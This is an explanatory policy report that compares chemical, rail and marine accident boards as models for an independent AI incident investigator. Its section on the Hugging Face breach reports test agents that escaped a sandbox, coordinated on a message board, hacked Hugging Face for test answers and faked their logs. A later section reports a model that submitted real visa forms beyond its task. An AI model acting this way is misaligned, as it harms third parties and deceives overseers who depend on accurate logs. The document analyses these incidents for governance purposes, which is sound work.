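# Designing an independent AI incident investigator: lessons from chemical, rail and marine accident boards

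## What accident investigation boards do, and why one is proposed for AI

An accident investigation board is a public body that finds out why an accident happened and recommends changes, without punishing anyone or making rules. Many countries have one for air crashes, and some have them for railways, shipping or chemical plants. The United States has the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (Chemical Safety Board, or CSB) and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which covers rail and marine accidents as well as air crashes. Britain has a Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) and a Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB). After a run of AI incidents in 2026, lawmakers and researchers have proposed a similar body for AI.

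After a fatal accident, several public bodies may examine what happened for different purposes. A prosecutor asks whether somebody committed a crime. A civil court, if the injured sue, decides who pays. A regulator, meaning a public body that can make or enforce binding safety rules, looks for breaches of those rules. The board's inspectors ask what happened, how, why, and what can stop it happening again, according to MAIB's *Information Leaflet* (2026). Under *The Merchant Shipping (Accident Reporting and Investigation) Regulations 2026*, in force since May, preventing future accidents is the "sole objective" of an MAIB inquiry. An inquiry with this as its only legal purpose, which settles neither fault nor liability, is called a blame-free investigation, though inspectors may still apportion blame as far as prevention requires it.

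The difference in purpose changes what investigators look for. In October 2024 two passenger trains collided head-on at about 30 mph at Talerddig in Wales, killing one passenger and seriously injuring four other people. The westbound train should have stopped in a passing loop but ran on into the single line beyond. Andrew Hall, who wrote the chief inspector's review in RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), attributes the overrun to slippery rails, the train's speed on the approach, and sanding equipment (which drops grit to help the wheels grip) that did not operate. He adds that "significant underlying factors" lay behind these. A court trying one person or company would need only some of these findings.

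The US senators who worked on the CSB's founding law in 1989 wanted the same breadth. The committee report in the US Senate's *Clean Air Act Amendments Legislative History* treats accidents with several causes as the norm, and the board was to investigate every contributing circumstance that somebody could change. This breadth makes findings less certain. The committee accepted that the board would usually use a looser standard of evidence than a court and might only be able to call something a likely influence.

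The division of labour has exceptions. The NTSB also does a court's work through a separate office, which hears appeals from pilots and mariners against penalties from the aviation regulator and the US Coast Guard. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* describes this work and reports that its judges held 16 hearings on aviation certificates that year.

### From the first call to the published reply

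The MAIB's procedure is a convenient example. Suppose a deckhand dies in a fall aboard a British-registered cargo ship on an international voyage.

The ship's master must notify the Chief Inspector of Marine Accidents as soon as possible and by the quickest means available, and the branch staffs a telephone line day and night. The owner must also call unless satisfied that the master already has. Anybody else may report the death, anonymously if they prefer. Trinity House's *Safety at sea*, an introduction to the branch from the lighthouse authority for England and Wales, mentions that inspectors sometimes learn of accidents from the news or social media. The master and owner must leave charts, log books and recordings unaltered, and must stop the voyage data recorder, the ship's equivalent of a flight recorder, from overwriting its data.

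The chief inspector then decides whether to investigate. In this case the regulations require an investigation, because a death on a ship of this kind counts as a "very serious marine casualty". For lesser accidents, the inspectors make a preliminary assessment, mostly from their desks, and usually decide within two weeks.

Two inspectors typically travel to the ship, where they interview the crew, photograph the scene, collect the recorder's data and send broken equipment away for testing. They then analyse the evidence, which Trinity House calls the heart of the investigation. They look for causal factors (events without which the accident would not have occurred when it did) and contributing factors. The chief inspector then considers whether these findings call for a safety recommendation, which is a formal, non-binding request that a named body take a stated action. According to Trinity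 House, the branch generally has the recipient's agreement before it issues one. This should make refusals rarer, but it may also make the requests milder.

The branch sends the draft report to everyone whose reputation it could harm and to the dead sailor's next of kin, who have 30 days to correct the facts or dispute the reasoning. It then publishes the report. The shipping company does not have to follow the inspectors' recommendations, but it must tell them whether it accepts and, if so, how it will proceed. If it refuses, or accepts only in part, the chief inspector normally publishes its comments in an annual report to the Secretary of State for Transport. The branch can do nothing further to compel the company. A legal duty to answer a recommendation, usually by a deadline and with reasons for any refusal, is called a duty to respond.

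American boards take much the same steps, except that presidential appointees vote on the result. The containership Dali struck Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge on 26 March 2024, collapsing the bridge and killing six construction workers. At a public meeting on 18 November 2025, almost twenty months later, the NTSB's members voted on recommendations for protecting bridges across the country from ships. That is slow even for an accident board. RAIB averaged 11.7 months for the ten full reports it published in 2025, and the Senate committee had expected the CSB to need about six.

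Investigators can issue warnings before an investigation ends if the danger is urgent. In November 2025 a passenger train hit a landslip at Shap in north-west England and derailed. By December, while still investigating, RAIB had warned the industry that lineside monitors might not detect some slope collapses.

### Where the four bodies came from

The NTSB is the oldest of the four and was not created in response to a single disaster. Its origins go back to the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which gave the Department of Commerce the job of investigating aircraft accidents. In 1967 Congress gathered the transport agencies into a new Department of Transportation and put the NTSB inside it, nominally independent. Congress took the board out of the department through the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, reasoning that no agency could do such work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent"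 from every other. An accident might expose failings in the department's own rules and operations. The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. One office handles marine accidents, and another handles railway, pipeline and hazardous materials accidents.

The MAIB was created after a ferry disaster. On 6 March 1987 the Herald of Free Enterprise flooded and capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and 193 people died. Mr Justice Sheen, who led the formal investigation, recommended that a body "wholly separate from the Department" should handle such inquiries so that the public could trust them. The Transport Secretary put the proposal into a bill the same year. Rob Loder, a principal inspector at the branch, told IMarEST (2024), the marine engineers' institute, that government agencies had "in effect" been investigating themselves. A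 minister's written answer in Hansard (1995), the record of Parliament, gives section 33 of the Merchant Shipping Act 1988 as the branch's legal basis. MAIB's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015) lists the branch's formation in 1989 as an outcome of the inquiry. Within weeks of opening, the branch had to investigate the sinking of the Marchioness, a Thames pleasure boat, in which 51 people died. MAIB's *25 years making the seas safer* (2014) counts 27 recommendations from that case.

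Britain's railways took another decade to get an independent investigator. On 5 October 1999 two commuter trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in west London, killing 31 people and injuring more than 400. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, examined the management and regulation of rail safety as well as the crash, and recommended an independent investigator. Parliament provided for one in the Railways and Transport Safety Act 2003. The *Railways and Transport Safety Act 2003 Explanatory Notes* (2003) describe a body that looks for root causes without apportioning blame and has no prosecution function. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) began work on 17 October 2005. By then, as the magazine RAIL notes, a 2004 European directive required every member state to set up an investigator independent of regulator and industry, so Britain would have needed one even without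 Cullen's recommendation.

The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, an air pollution law, created the CSB, but it did not begin operating until January 1998. Its designers modeled it on the NTSB. The original bill would have let the heads of two regulating departments, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Labor, appoint four of the five members between them. The committee instead gave every appointment to the president, with the Senate's consent, and added wording to stop any other official from reviewing or altering the board's reports before release. Today the board has five seats, not all of them filled. CSB's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes it as an independent agency that issues no citations or fines.

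The two American boards stand outside the departments they may have to criticise, while both British branches belong to the Department for Transport. Read literally, Congress's 1974 standard would rule out the British arrangement, and the phrase "wholly separate from the Department" is hard to reconcile with that arrangement too. The MAIB's independence is operational. Its chief inspector reports directly to the Secretary of State, and since 2015 the branch has shared a building with the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, the regulator whose work it may have to criticise. The Senate committee accepted a similar link. Its version of the CSB would have sat within the EPA for accounting and personnel purposes, as long as the EPA could not direct its inquiries. The common requirement is that the regulator must not control the investigation. Whether a board can safely depend on a department for its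 budget is a separate and harder question.

### Cullen's three parties

Lord Cullen recommended an investigator and a separate body to set the rail industry's standards, now RSSB, and wanted safety regulation to stay independent. Accounts of the resulting three-way structure differ slightly. In *Ladbroke Grove 25 years was era defining event*, Turner (2024), at the rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), counts standards-setting, investigation and regulation. Hall, at RAIB, counts the regulator, the investigator and the industry itself, which has the legal duty to run trains safely. An RAIB anniversary statement places RSSB within the industry. In both accounts, the regulator and the investigator are separate bodies.

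The main reason to separate investigation from regulation is that the regulator's own failures may be among the causes of an accident. The Senate committee thought an agency with both jobs was unlikely to admit quickly that its existing rules had been too weak to prevent an accident. It had also noticed that such agencies tended to concentrate on breaches of existing rules and almost ignore causes that broke no rule, which gave them nothing to enforce.

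A recent air accident illustrates the first worry. In January 2024 a door-sized panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The NTSB found that bolts meant to hold the panel were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. It blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory staff, and said that "ineffective" surveillance and audit planning by the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had contributed. If the FAA had run the inquiry, its staff would have had to report their own agency's failings.

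The committee also wanted the board to prompt the EPA to act. The same bill gave the agency new power to make accident-prevention rules for hazardous plants, and the senators doubted that it would use this power if left to itself. They thought that writing deadlines and lists of hazards into the statute would be too rigid at so early a stage, so they created a board that could propose specific rules and required the EPA to give a formal public reply. The senators wanted "organizational tension" between the two. Hall describes the British railway in similar terms, with three independent parties and "a little bit of inbuilt conflict".

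Similar incidents can recur even after a board has investigated and made recommendations. In 2022 a train took a low-speed turnout at Spital Junction, near Peterborough, so fast that it almost overturned. The driver had misread the junction signal and accelerated as if the route were straight. A near-identical incident happened at the same place in 2023, followed by others at Manor Park in 2024 and Grantham in February 2025. By then the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) had completed two investigations, but its recommendations were still open. RAIB wrote to the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, which has since been pressing the industry to control the risk. Two more trains overspeeded in the same way before the end of 2025.

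Hall nonetheless credits the three-way structure with "a huge safety benefit" over twenty years, though he ran one of the three parties. British railways have become safer on nearly every significant measure in that time, but the anniversary statement also credits technology, organisational change and a better understanding of risk. There was also no British railway operating without the structure over the same period for comparison.

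### Why look beyond aviation

Air accident investigation is the obvious model for a new board, but an unusual one. Congress requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, but only significant events in other kinds of transport, and in 2025 the aviation office produced 1,357 of the board's 1,436 reports. Rail, marine and chemical investigators have to be much more selective about their cases, and AI incident investigators would almost certainly have to be selective too.

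The recipients of recommendations also differ. American air investigators deal mainly with one powerful regulator, the FAA, and with the manufacturers and airlines it already supervises closely. The CSB writes to companies, trade associations, standards bodies, labour groups and at least two federal regulators, one of which the Senate suspected of reluctance before the board existed. Marine investigators deal with foreign ships as well as domestic ones. AI looks more like these industries than like aviation because its companies are diverse, its standards are new, and its regulator may be weak or missing.

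That argument is an inference from how the bodies are set up. The NTSB's figures for 2025 do not support the further claim that recommendations fare best in aviation and unevenly elsewhere. The board closed 17 aviation recommendations as acceptable and 8 as unacceptable, against 113 and 12 for all kinds of transport together, though one year of one board's decisions cannot settle the matter. Public attention is even harder to compare. An airliner crash surely draws more of it than a track worker's narrow escape, but that is common sense and not a measurement. The better reason to study the rail, marine and chemical boards is that they have worked under conditions like those a new AI body would face, some of them bad.

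### The case for an AI investigator

New laws in some places require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to report certain incidents to the authorities. This is like requiring a ship's master to report an accident to the MAIB, but the laws do not by themselves provide for an independent investigation. The developer still holds most of the evidence and may well write the only detailed account of what went wrong, which leaves it in roughly the position of the British agencies before 1989. People who want an independent investigator hope to fill that gap early enough for other companies to learn from the failure. Unlike the four boards when they began, the investigator would have no established regulator to send recommendations to.

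## Deciding which incidents are reported and investigated

Anyone designing an accident investigation board has to decide early what companies must report to it, which events it must investigate, and which it may leave alone. The four boards have different rules on these points, and the reporting rules do not always match the duty to investigate. The CSB, for instance, must investigate some events that no company is required to report to it.

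### What each board must investigate

RAIB's rules are the easiest to follow. The Railways (Accident Investigation and Reporting) Regulations 2005 list the accidents and incidents that railway and tramway companies must report. RAIB must investigate the serious ones, including any derailment or collision that kills somebody, seriously injures five or more people, or extensively damages trains, infrastructure or the environment. It must also investigate events that could have led to a serious accident "under slightly different circumstances", and events with an obvious bearing on how the railway regulates or manages safety. It may investigate any other reportable accident if doing so would improve safety.

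A near miss is an event that did little or no harm but could have done serious harm in slightly different circumstances. At Norwood Junction in south London, a train departed with a wheelchair ramp still attached to one of its doorways. The ramp dragged along the platform and three people had to get out of its way, but nobody was hurt. RAIB investigated the event in full. One cause was the driver's use of a mobile phone, a problem RAIB had come across in earlier accidents.

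The argument for investigating near misses is that they tend to come before accidents. Andrew Hall, the chief inspector, lists five occasions on which track workers misunderstood which lines were closed and were nearly killed. Then, in March 2026, a train struck and killed a track worker in Hertfordshire. One death after several close calls is weak evidence, and inspectors are still investigating it, but the argument does not depend on that case. Where fatal accidents are rare, a board that studied only deaths would have very little evidence about the risk, and almost none in a year without deaths. Hall also suspects that staff under-report near misses, which makes fatal accidents look more random than they are.

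The CSB has a similar duty on paper. According to CSB's *FY 2025 Performance and Accountability Report* (2026), Congress charged it with investigating chemical releases that kill, seriously injure or do substantial property damage, and releases that could have killed or injured a number of people among the general public. But companies have to report a release only if it caused a death, a serious injury or substantial damage, so the board has to hear of such near misses some other way.

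The accidents that the MAIB must investigate include those that cause a death, the total loss of a ship or severe environmental damage, and it can choose whether to investigate the rest. The NTSB must investigate railway accidents that kill someone or cause substantial damage, but it can choose which trespasser and level-crossing deaths to investigate.

The NTSB shares marine investigations with the US Coast Guard, which also regulates shipping by inspecting ships and licensing mariners. Operators report accidents to the Coast Guard, which makes a preliminary inquiry. If it finds a "major marine casualty", the NTSB becomes involved, and either body may lead the investigation. Their joint regulations define a major marine casualty as an accident that kills six or more people, destroys a powered vessel of at least 100 gross tons, causes property damage above a set sum, or creates a serious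 threat from hazardous materials. The regulations also provide for the NTSB to conduct the investigation when both bodies agree that an accident raises significant questions about the Coast Guard's own safety work, such as search and rescue or the control of ship traffic.

After the Dali hit the Baltimore bridge, the NTSB led the safety investigation while the Coast Guard convened its own board, which could also look for misconduct and breaches of the law. Under this arrangement, witnesses may have to face two sets of investigators. A less obvious weakness is that the independent board relies on the regulator for the initial assessment of the facts. A country that gave AI incident reports to a regulator and investigations to a separate board would risk the same reliance.

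### How many reports become investigations

RAIB received 488 notifications in 2025 and carried out 54 preliminary examinations. Sixteen of these became full investigations, or 3.3% of the notifications. The branch took some other action on 22 of the remaining 38. Eight became safety digests, short reports that draw lessons without making recommendations. The branch usually publishes a digest when it has investigated something similar before or when the main issue was compliance with existing rules. Five examinations led to reviews of the industry. The branch closed seven by writing to the coroner and two with letters to industry explaining why it would not investigate. It took no further action on the other sixteen.

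The CSB received 120 reports in the fiscal year to September 2025 and sent staff to investigate six new incidents. In 2024, the latest year with full figures, the MAIB received 1,515 reports within its remit and started 15 investigations, according to its *Marine Accident Recommendations and Statistics* (2025).

| Board | Period | Reports | Investigations started | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIB | 2025 | 488 | 16 | 3.3% |
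| CSB | Year to September 2025 | 120 | 6 | 5.0% |
| MAIB | 2024 | 1,515 | 15 | 1.0% |

Of the three, the CSB probably leaves the largest amount of serious harm uninvestigated, although on these figures it looks the least selective. All 120 of its reports concerned releases that had killed or seriously injured people or done substantial damage, whereas RAIB's 488 include events in which nobody was hurt. The MAIB's total includes many minor events. Nautilus Federation's *MAIB 2025 data shows persistent risk of accidents* gives 1,521 occurrences for 2025. Of the 880 that involved merchant ships, 596 were "marine incidents", the category for events that fall short of a casualty. If RAIB and the MAIB counted only harmful events, the shares they investigate would rise, but the increase cannot be calculated from the published totals.

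The boards also count investigations differently. The CSB counts deployments, and one of its six covered two releases, in Ohio and Tennessee, at plants with the same owner. MAIB's *Current investigations* separates preliminary assessments from investigations, which lead to a published report, but two of the fifteen investigations MAIB counted for 2024 ended as preliminary assessments. Without those two, the share falls to 0.9%.

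Workload also affects which accidents are investigated. In 2019 the MAIB started 22 investigations from 1,075 reports, about 2%. By the start of 2024 it had 41 investigations in progress, which its chief inspector, Andrew Moll, called "unrealistically high", so it became more selective about cases it was not required to investigate. It also encouraged foreign authorities to lead when their own ships had accidents in British waters. These changes helped to clear the backlog, but an accident the MAIB would have investigated in 2019 might not have qualified in 2024, even though neither the law nor the danger had changed. Designers who give a new board wide discretion should expect its threshold for investigating to change with its caseload.

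### The CSB's missing reporting rule

The CSB had no reporting rule for its first 22 years of operation, although the 1990 law that created it required it to write one. It learned of accidents mainly from the news and other agencies. Environmental groups sued, and in 2019 a federal judge ordered the board to issue a rule. The rule took effect in March 2020 and applies to the owner or operator of any fixed site where a release causes a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage.

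By September 2025 companies had reported more than 555 incidents in 43 states. People died at 87 of the sites and were seriously injured at 308, and 260 had substantial property damage, with some sites in more than one group. Since it opened in 1998, the board has sent investigators to a little over 180 incidents. Companies reported about three times that many serious accidents in the rule's first five and a half years.

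The board began publishing the data in July 2022. Since January 2025 it has also published summaries of accidents that it lacked the resources to investigate. The first three volumes cover 81 incidents, which killed 14 people, seriously injured 65 and caused more than $3.5 billion in property damage. The rule made it possible to compare these with the 24 incidents covered by the board's final reports over the previous three years, which involved more deaths, 28, but somewhat less damage, at just over $3 billion.

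A reporting rule is therefore useful even to a board that can investigate only a few cases a year, because it lets others see which incidents the board did not investigate. It does not solve the problem of near misses, since an incident must still cause harm to be reportable. The delay is also a warning to anyone drafting a law for AI, because the CSB wrote the rule Congress had ordered only after a lawsuit.

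### What AI developers must report

Three American states have passed laws that make frontier developers report "critical safety incidents": California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. They define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or bodily injury;
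- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- harm on a catastrophic scale, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- deception, where a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get round its controls or monitoring. The model must do this outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

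Under California's SB 53, only deception can be reportable before anybody is hurt. If railways worked on this basis, the Norwood Junction incident would have been reported only if the ramp had hit somebody. The bill's July 2025 draft was wider and required companies to disclose intrusions that stole or altered a model's core code and could lead to safety risks. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*, a small change before the vote removed the requirement to report such an intrusion if it did no harm.

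In California, developers have 15 days to report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. New York's law allows 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the state's public records law will not apply to the reports, so outsiders may never see them. The CSB, by contrast, publishes its incident data on its website. Arnold and Llerena describe existing laws as requiring little more than a date and a short summary.

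The EU's threshold is lower in some respects. Under its AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice have five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. However, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to share the lessons routinely with the rest of the industry.

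The United States has no federal equivalent. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, September 2026) found no single federal law aimed at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and no broad duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. Its researchers had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity. They ran the models as agents, meaning programs that take a series of actions on their own, inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents escaped the sandbox and worked out that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test. They then broke into its servers to get the answers, though no human had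 told them to. OpenAI (2026) describes the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

The agents had also been writing to each other on an improvised message board. About 1,200 of them found it and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, began to contain it, and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and made its role public on 21 July. It also informed the maker of a piece of software that the agents had exploited, and said it would notify the owners of other online services whose accounts they had used. GovAI adds that OpenAI notified the EU authorities. A reporting duty that fell only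 on the developer would not have helped while OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing, which is a reason to let victims report as well. The MAIB already accepts reports from anyone.

California did not require a report. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. Since there had been no injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, only the deception category could have applied. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, went through its conditions one at a time:

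- Had the models deceived their developer? Possibly, since they got round its restrictions and used stolen answers. But they might simply have used every means available, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it.
- Did it happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour? Arguably it did, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and did not plan an attack on a real company.
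- Did it show materially increased catastrophic risk? This was the hardest condition to meet, since any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk to some extent and this breach was a long way from mass casualties.

They concluded that it was "arguably" not reportable. Some of the evidence on deception came out later, in the outside investigators' report of 26 August, which found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This seems to strengthen the case on the first condition, though it does not help with the third. Snow spoke more than two weeks before that report was published. Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the law is that a company does not have to report an event until it knows whether the event involved deception or raised the risk of catastrophe, which is what reporting is meant to find out. A railway company does not need to know why a train passed a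 red signal before reporting it.

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the legislature never meant SB 53 to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair point about the law's purpose, and a state office swamped with routine reports might miss the important ones. But the breach was far from routine, and OpenAI itself called it "unprecedented". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, would have covered it. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024, so nobody can test the claim.

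### Who investigated, and what they left out

No public body had a duty to find out why the breach happened, so OpenAI arranged most of the work itself. It carried out its own review, with the security firm CrowdStrike among its advisers, and published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. The same day, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them for it.

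Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist carried out the investigation, spending a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers 26 June to 13 July and concentrates on 7 to 13 July. According to the copy of their statement reposted by beSpacific (2026), their remit excluded the earlier incidents during training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the way OpenAI investigated. Mission Local reports that they also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

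The period under review ended six days before OpenAI's alarm went off, so the outside investigators could explain how the agents behaved but could not judge how the company detected the breach or how well it responded. OpenAI has acknowledged that agents were already using a message board in May, and that an internal team noticed this, along with forbidden internet access, late that month. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not see the significance of these findings. An accident board would probably have made the reason for this one of its main questions, much as RAIB looks for the management failures behind a driver's mistake. So far, the only detailed explanation comes from OpenAI.

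Arnold and Llerena also asked whether there had been similar incidents before, and under what safeguards OpenAI would restart its tests. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their systems had also got into outside organisations' computers without authorisation. SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

A coalition of 15 states then demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California opened a formal investigation in August, and at the end of September its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena, a court-enforceable order to hand over documents or give testimony. He sued on 16 November. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost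 control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports, notified the organisations affected and engaged constructively with the attorney general. It also argued that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI developer has found.

A court has yet to decide who is right. The lawsuit may bring out facts that the voluntary reports omitted, but Bonta has to prove breaches of consumer protection and nuisance law, and OpenAI has good reason to defend itself. Neither side is responsible for working out what other developers should change.

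### Visa forms and the case for a lower threshold

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts a much smaller incident, which Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. During a test, one of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, together with other unintended actions by its models.

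This looks like a near miss. Nobody was harmed, and nothing in Hoefer's account suggests deception, so the state laws would almost certainly not have required a report. But the same error on a website that moved money or placed orders could have been costly, and a developer whose own test pages sometimes fail to load would want to know about it.

Near misses are harder to define for AI than for railways. A railway inspector who sees a train take a junction at three times the proper speed knows what could have happened, because trains have overturned that way before. Investigators of AI incidents have a much shorter record, so one might see the visa forms as a clerical nuisance and another as a model ignoring the limits of its task. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) adopts a working definition of an incident that includes any event that could have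 caused harm but did not, and notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. Read literally, that definition covers a great many events. RAIB's phrase about slightly different circumstances is probably a better starting point because it is narrower, depending on how close the event came to a serious accident.

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of the events that would most change what the government or the public believes about the risks, rather than select events by the kind of harm. These would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety and security measures. Arnold and Llerena argue that many kinds of event can be reportable as long as each report takes little work. Developers could send a simple notice first and the details later, or combine minor events in periodic reports. GovAI also wants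 near misses included. The volume of reports looks manageable, since 80 losses of control at one company, if the allegation is accurate, is about as many reports as RAIB receives in two months, and RAIB takes only about one in nine as far as a preliminary examination.

Reporting rules also determine whose incidents count. The state laws apply to frontier developers, but Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that serious incidents can start elsewhere. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download and run on their own machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. By early 2026, people had also deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of software tools for AI agents. A rule covering only the largest developers would miss an accident involving these models or tools unless one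 of those developers' models was also involved. The railway and marine rules avoid this problem because they apply based on the event and the vehicle, regardless of who built it.

The visa forms prompted a federal response. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Days later it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the disclosure process. Federal agencies then issued voluntary guidance on incidents during training. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

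## Getting the evidence: legal powers and technical access

The company under investigation usually holds most of the records, equipment and testimony an investigator needs. Many companies hand these over willingly, but compulsory powers matter when one refuses. The four boards differ more in what happens after a refusal than in what they can demand.

### What inspectors can demand

Under the Merchant Shipping Act 1995, MAIB inspectors can order everyone at the scene to leave it undisturbed. Anyone they reasonably believe to have relevant information must answer their questions and sign a declaration that the answers are true. MAIB says the evidence it gathers is legally protected from release. RAIB has similar powers under the Railways and Transport Safety Act 2003. The American boards rely on subpoenas, and the CSB can also order companies that handle extremely hazardous substances to answer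 written questions.

| Board | Where inspectors can go and what they can take | Answers and documents | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIB | UK premises, British ships anywhere, foreign ships in UK waters; they can remove equipment | People must answer questions and produce records | Criminal offence, with a fine or up to two years in prison |
| RAIB | Railway property and neighbouring land; they can seize evidence | People must answer questions and produce records | Criminal offence |
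| NTSB | The accident site and the wreckage; they can inspect related records and facilities | Subpoena | The board sues in a federal court; defying the judge's order is contempt |
| CSB | The site of a harmful release; they can inspect records and take samples | Subpoena and written questions | The government sues on the board's behalf; defying the judge's order is contempt |

A ship's officer who refuses to answer an MAIB inspector commits an offence immediately. An American company that ignores a subpoena risks little more than legal fees until a judge orders it to comply, and a company facing large lawsuits may decide the delay is worth the fees. In Britain, though, the MAIB does not prosecute, so someone else has to take the case to a criminal court, and a conviction many months later does not give investigators the missing document.

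If inspectors are refused evidence, they can seize it, which works well for physical objects such as a broken winch. Seizure would work less well at an AI company, because its records may be on servers in several countries and outsiders would need the company's staff to tell them where to look. An AI incident investigator would therefore depend mostly on its power to make people answer questions and produce records. Some investigators have lacked this power, including the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that studied major hacks and could not issue subpoenas.

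### Transocean and the floating rig

On 20 April 2010 a well named Macondo blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, about fifty miles offshore. Gas exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig drilling the well, and eleven workers died. The resulting oil spill was the worst offshore spill in American history. Transocean owned the rig and BP was in charge of the well.

The CSB asked Transocean to preserve all relevant evidence, according to Legal Newsline's *Transocean loses appeal to withhold documents from safety board*. It then served five subpoenas for written answers to questions and company records, including documents from Transocean's internal investigation. Transocean did not fully comply, arguing that the board had no right to request the information because the accident was outside its jurisdiction.

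American courts rarely block such subpoenas. The appeals court's majority opinion in *United States of America v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling, Incorporated* (Reavley, 2014) set out the usual test. The agency must have statutory authority for the subpoena, the information must be reasonably relevant, and the demand must not be unreasonably broad or burdensome. The government's initial burden of proof on these points is "minimal". On appeal, Transocean focused on the agency's authority, making two arguments.

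Transocean first argued that the rig was not a "stationary source". The Clean Air Act limits the CSB to releases into the air from such sources, which it defines to cover buildings, structures, equipment, installations and "substance emitting stationary activities". The Deepwater Horizon floated, could travel under its own power, and counted as a vessel in maritime law. Reavley replied that maritime law does not settle the meaning of a term that the Clean Air Act itself defines. The rig's thrusters had held it over the well for about two months, and 5,000 feet of drill pipe connected it to the wellhead. He considered the whole drilling installation, from rig to seabed, stationary.

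Transocean's other argument depended partly on how to read a clause in the Act, which bars the CSB from investigating "marine oil spills, which the National Transportation Safety Board is authorized to investigate". If the words after the comma describe all marine oil spills, the CSB may not investigate any of them, but if they limit the ban, it may still investigate spills that the NTSB cannot. Reavley read them as a limit, because the previous sentence of the Act uses "which" in that way twice. He also found that the NTSB had no authority over this accident, since the rig was drilling and not transporting people or goods. In any case, he agreed with the trial judge that the CSB was investigating the escape of gas and the explosion, not the spill.

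The third judge, Edith Jones, dissented, writing that treating a vessel as a stationary source was "like holding a pig is a pony". She compared the rig to a hovering helicopter, which stays in one place but which nobody would call stationary. She also warned that the majority's reasoning would make the CSB's authority depend on the facts of each case. That objection has force even if the majority was right about this rig, because the next company could still dispute the CSB's authority over its own facility.

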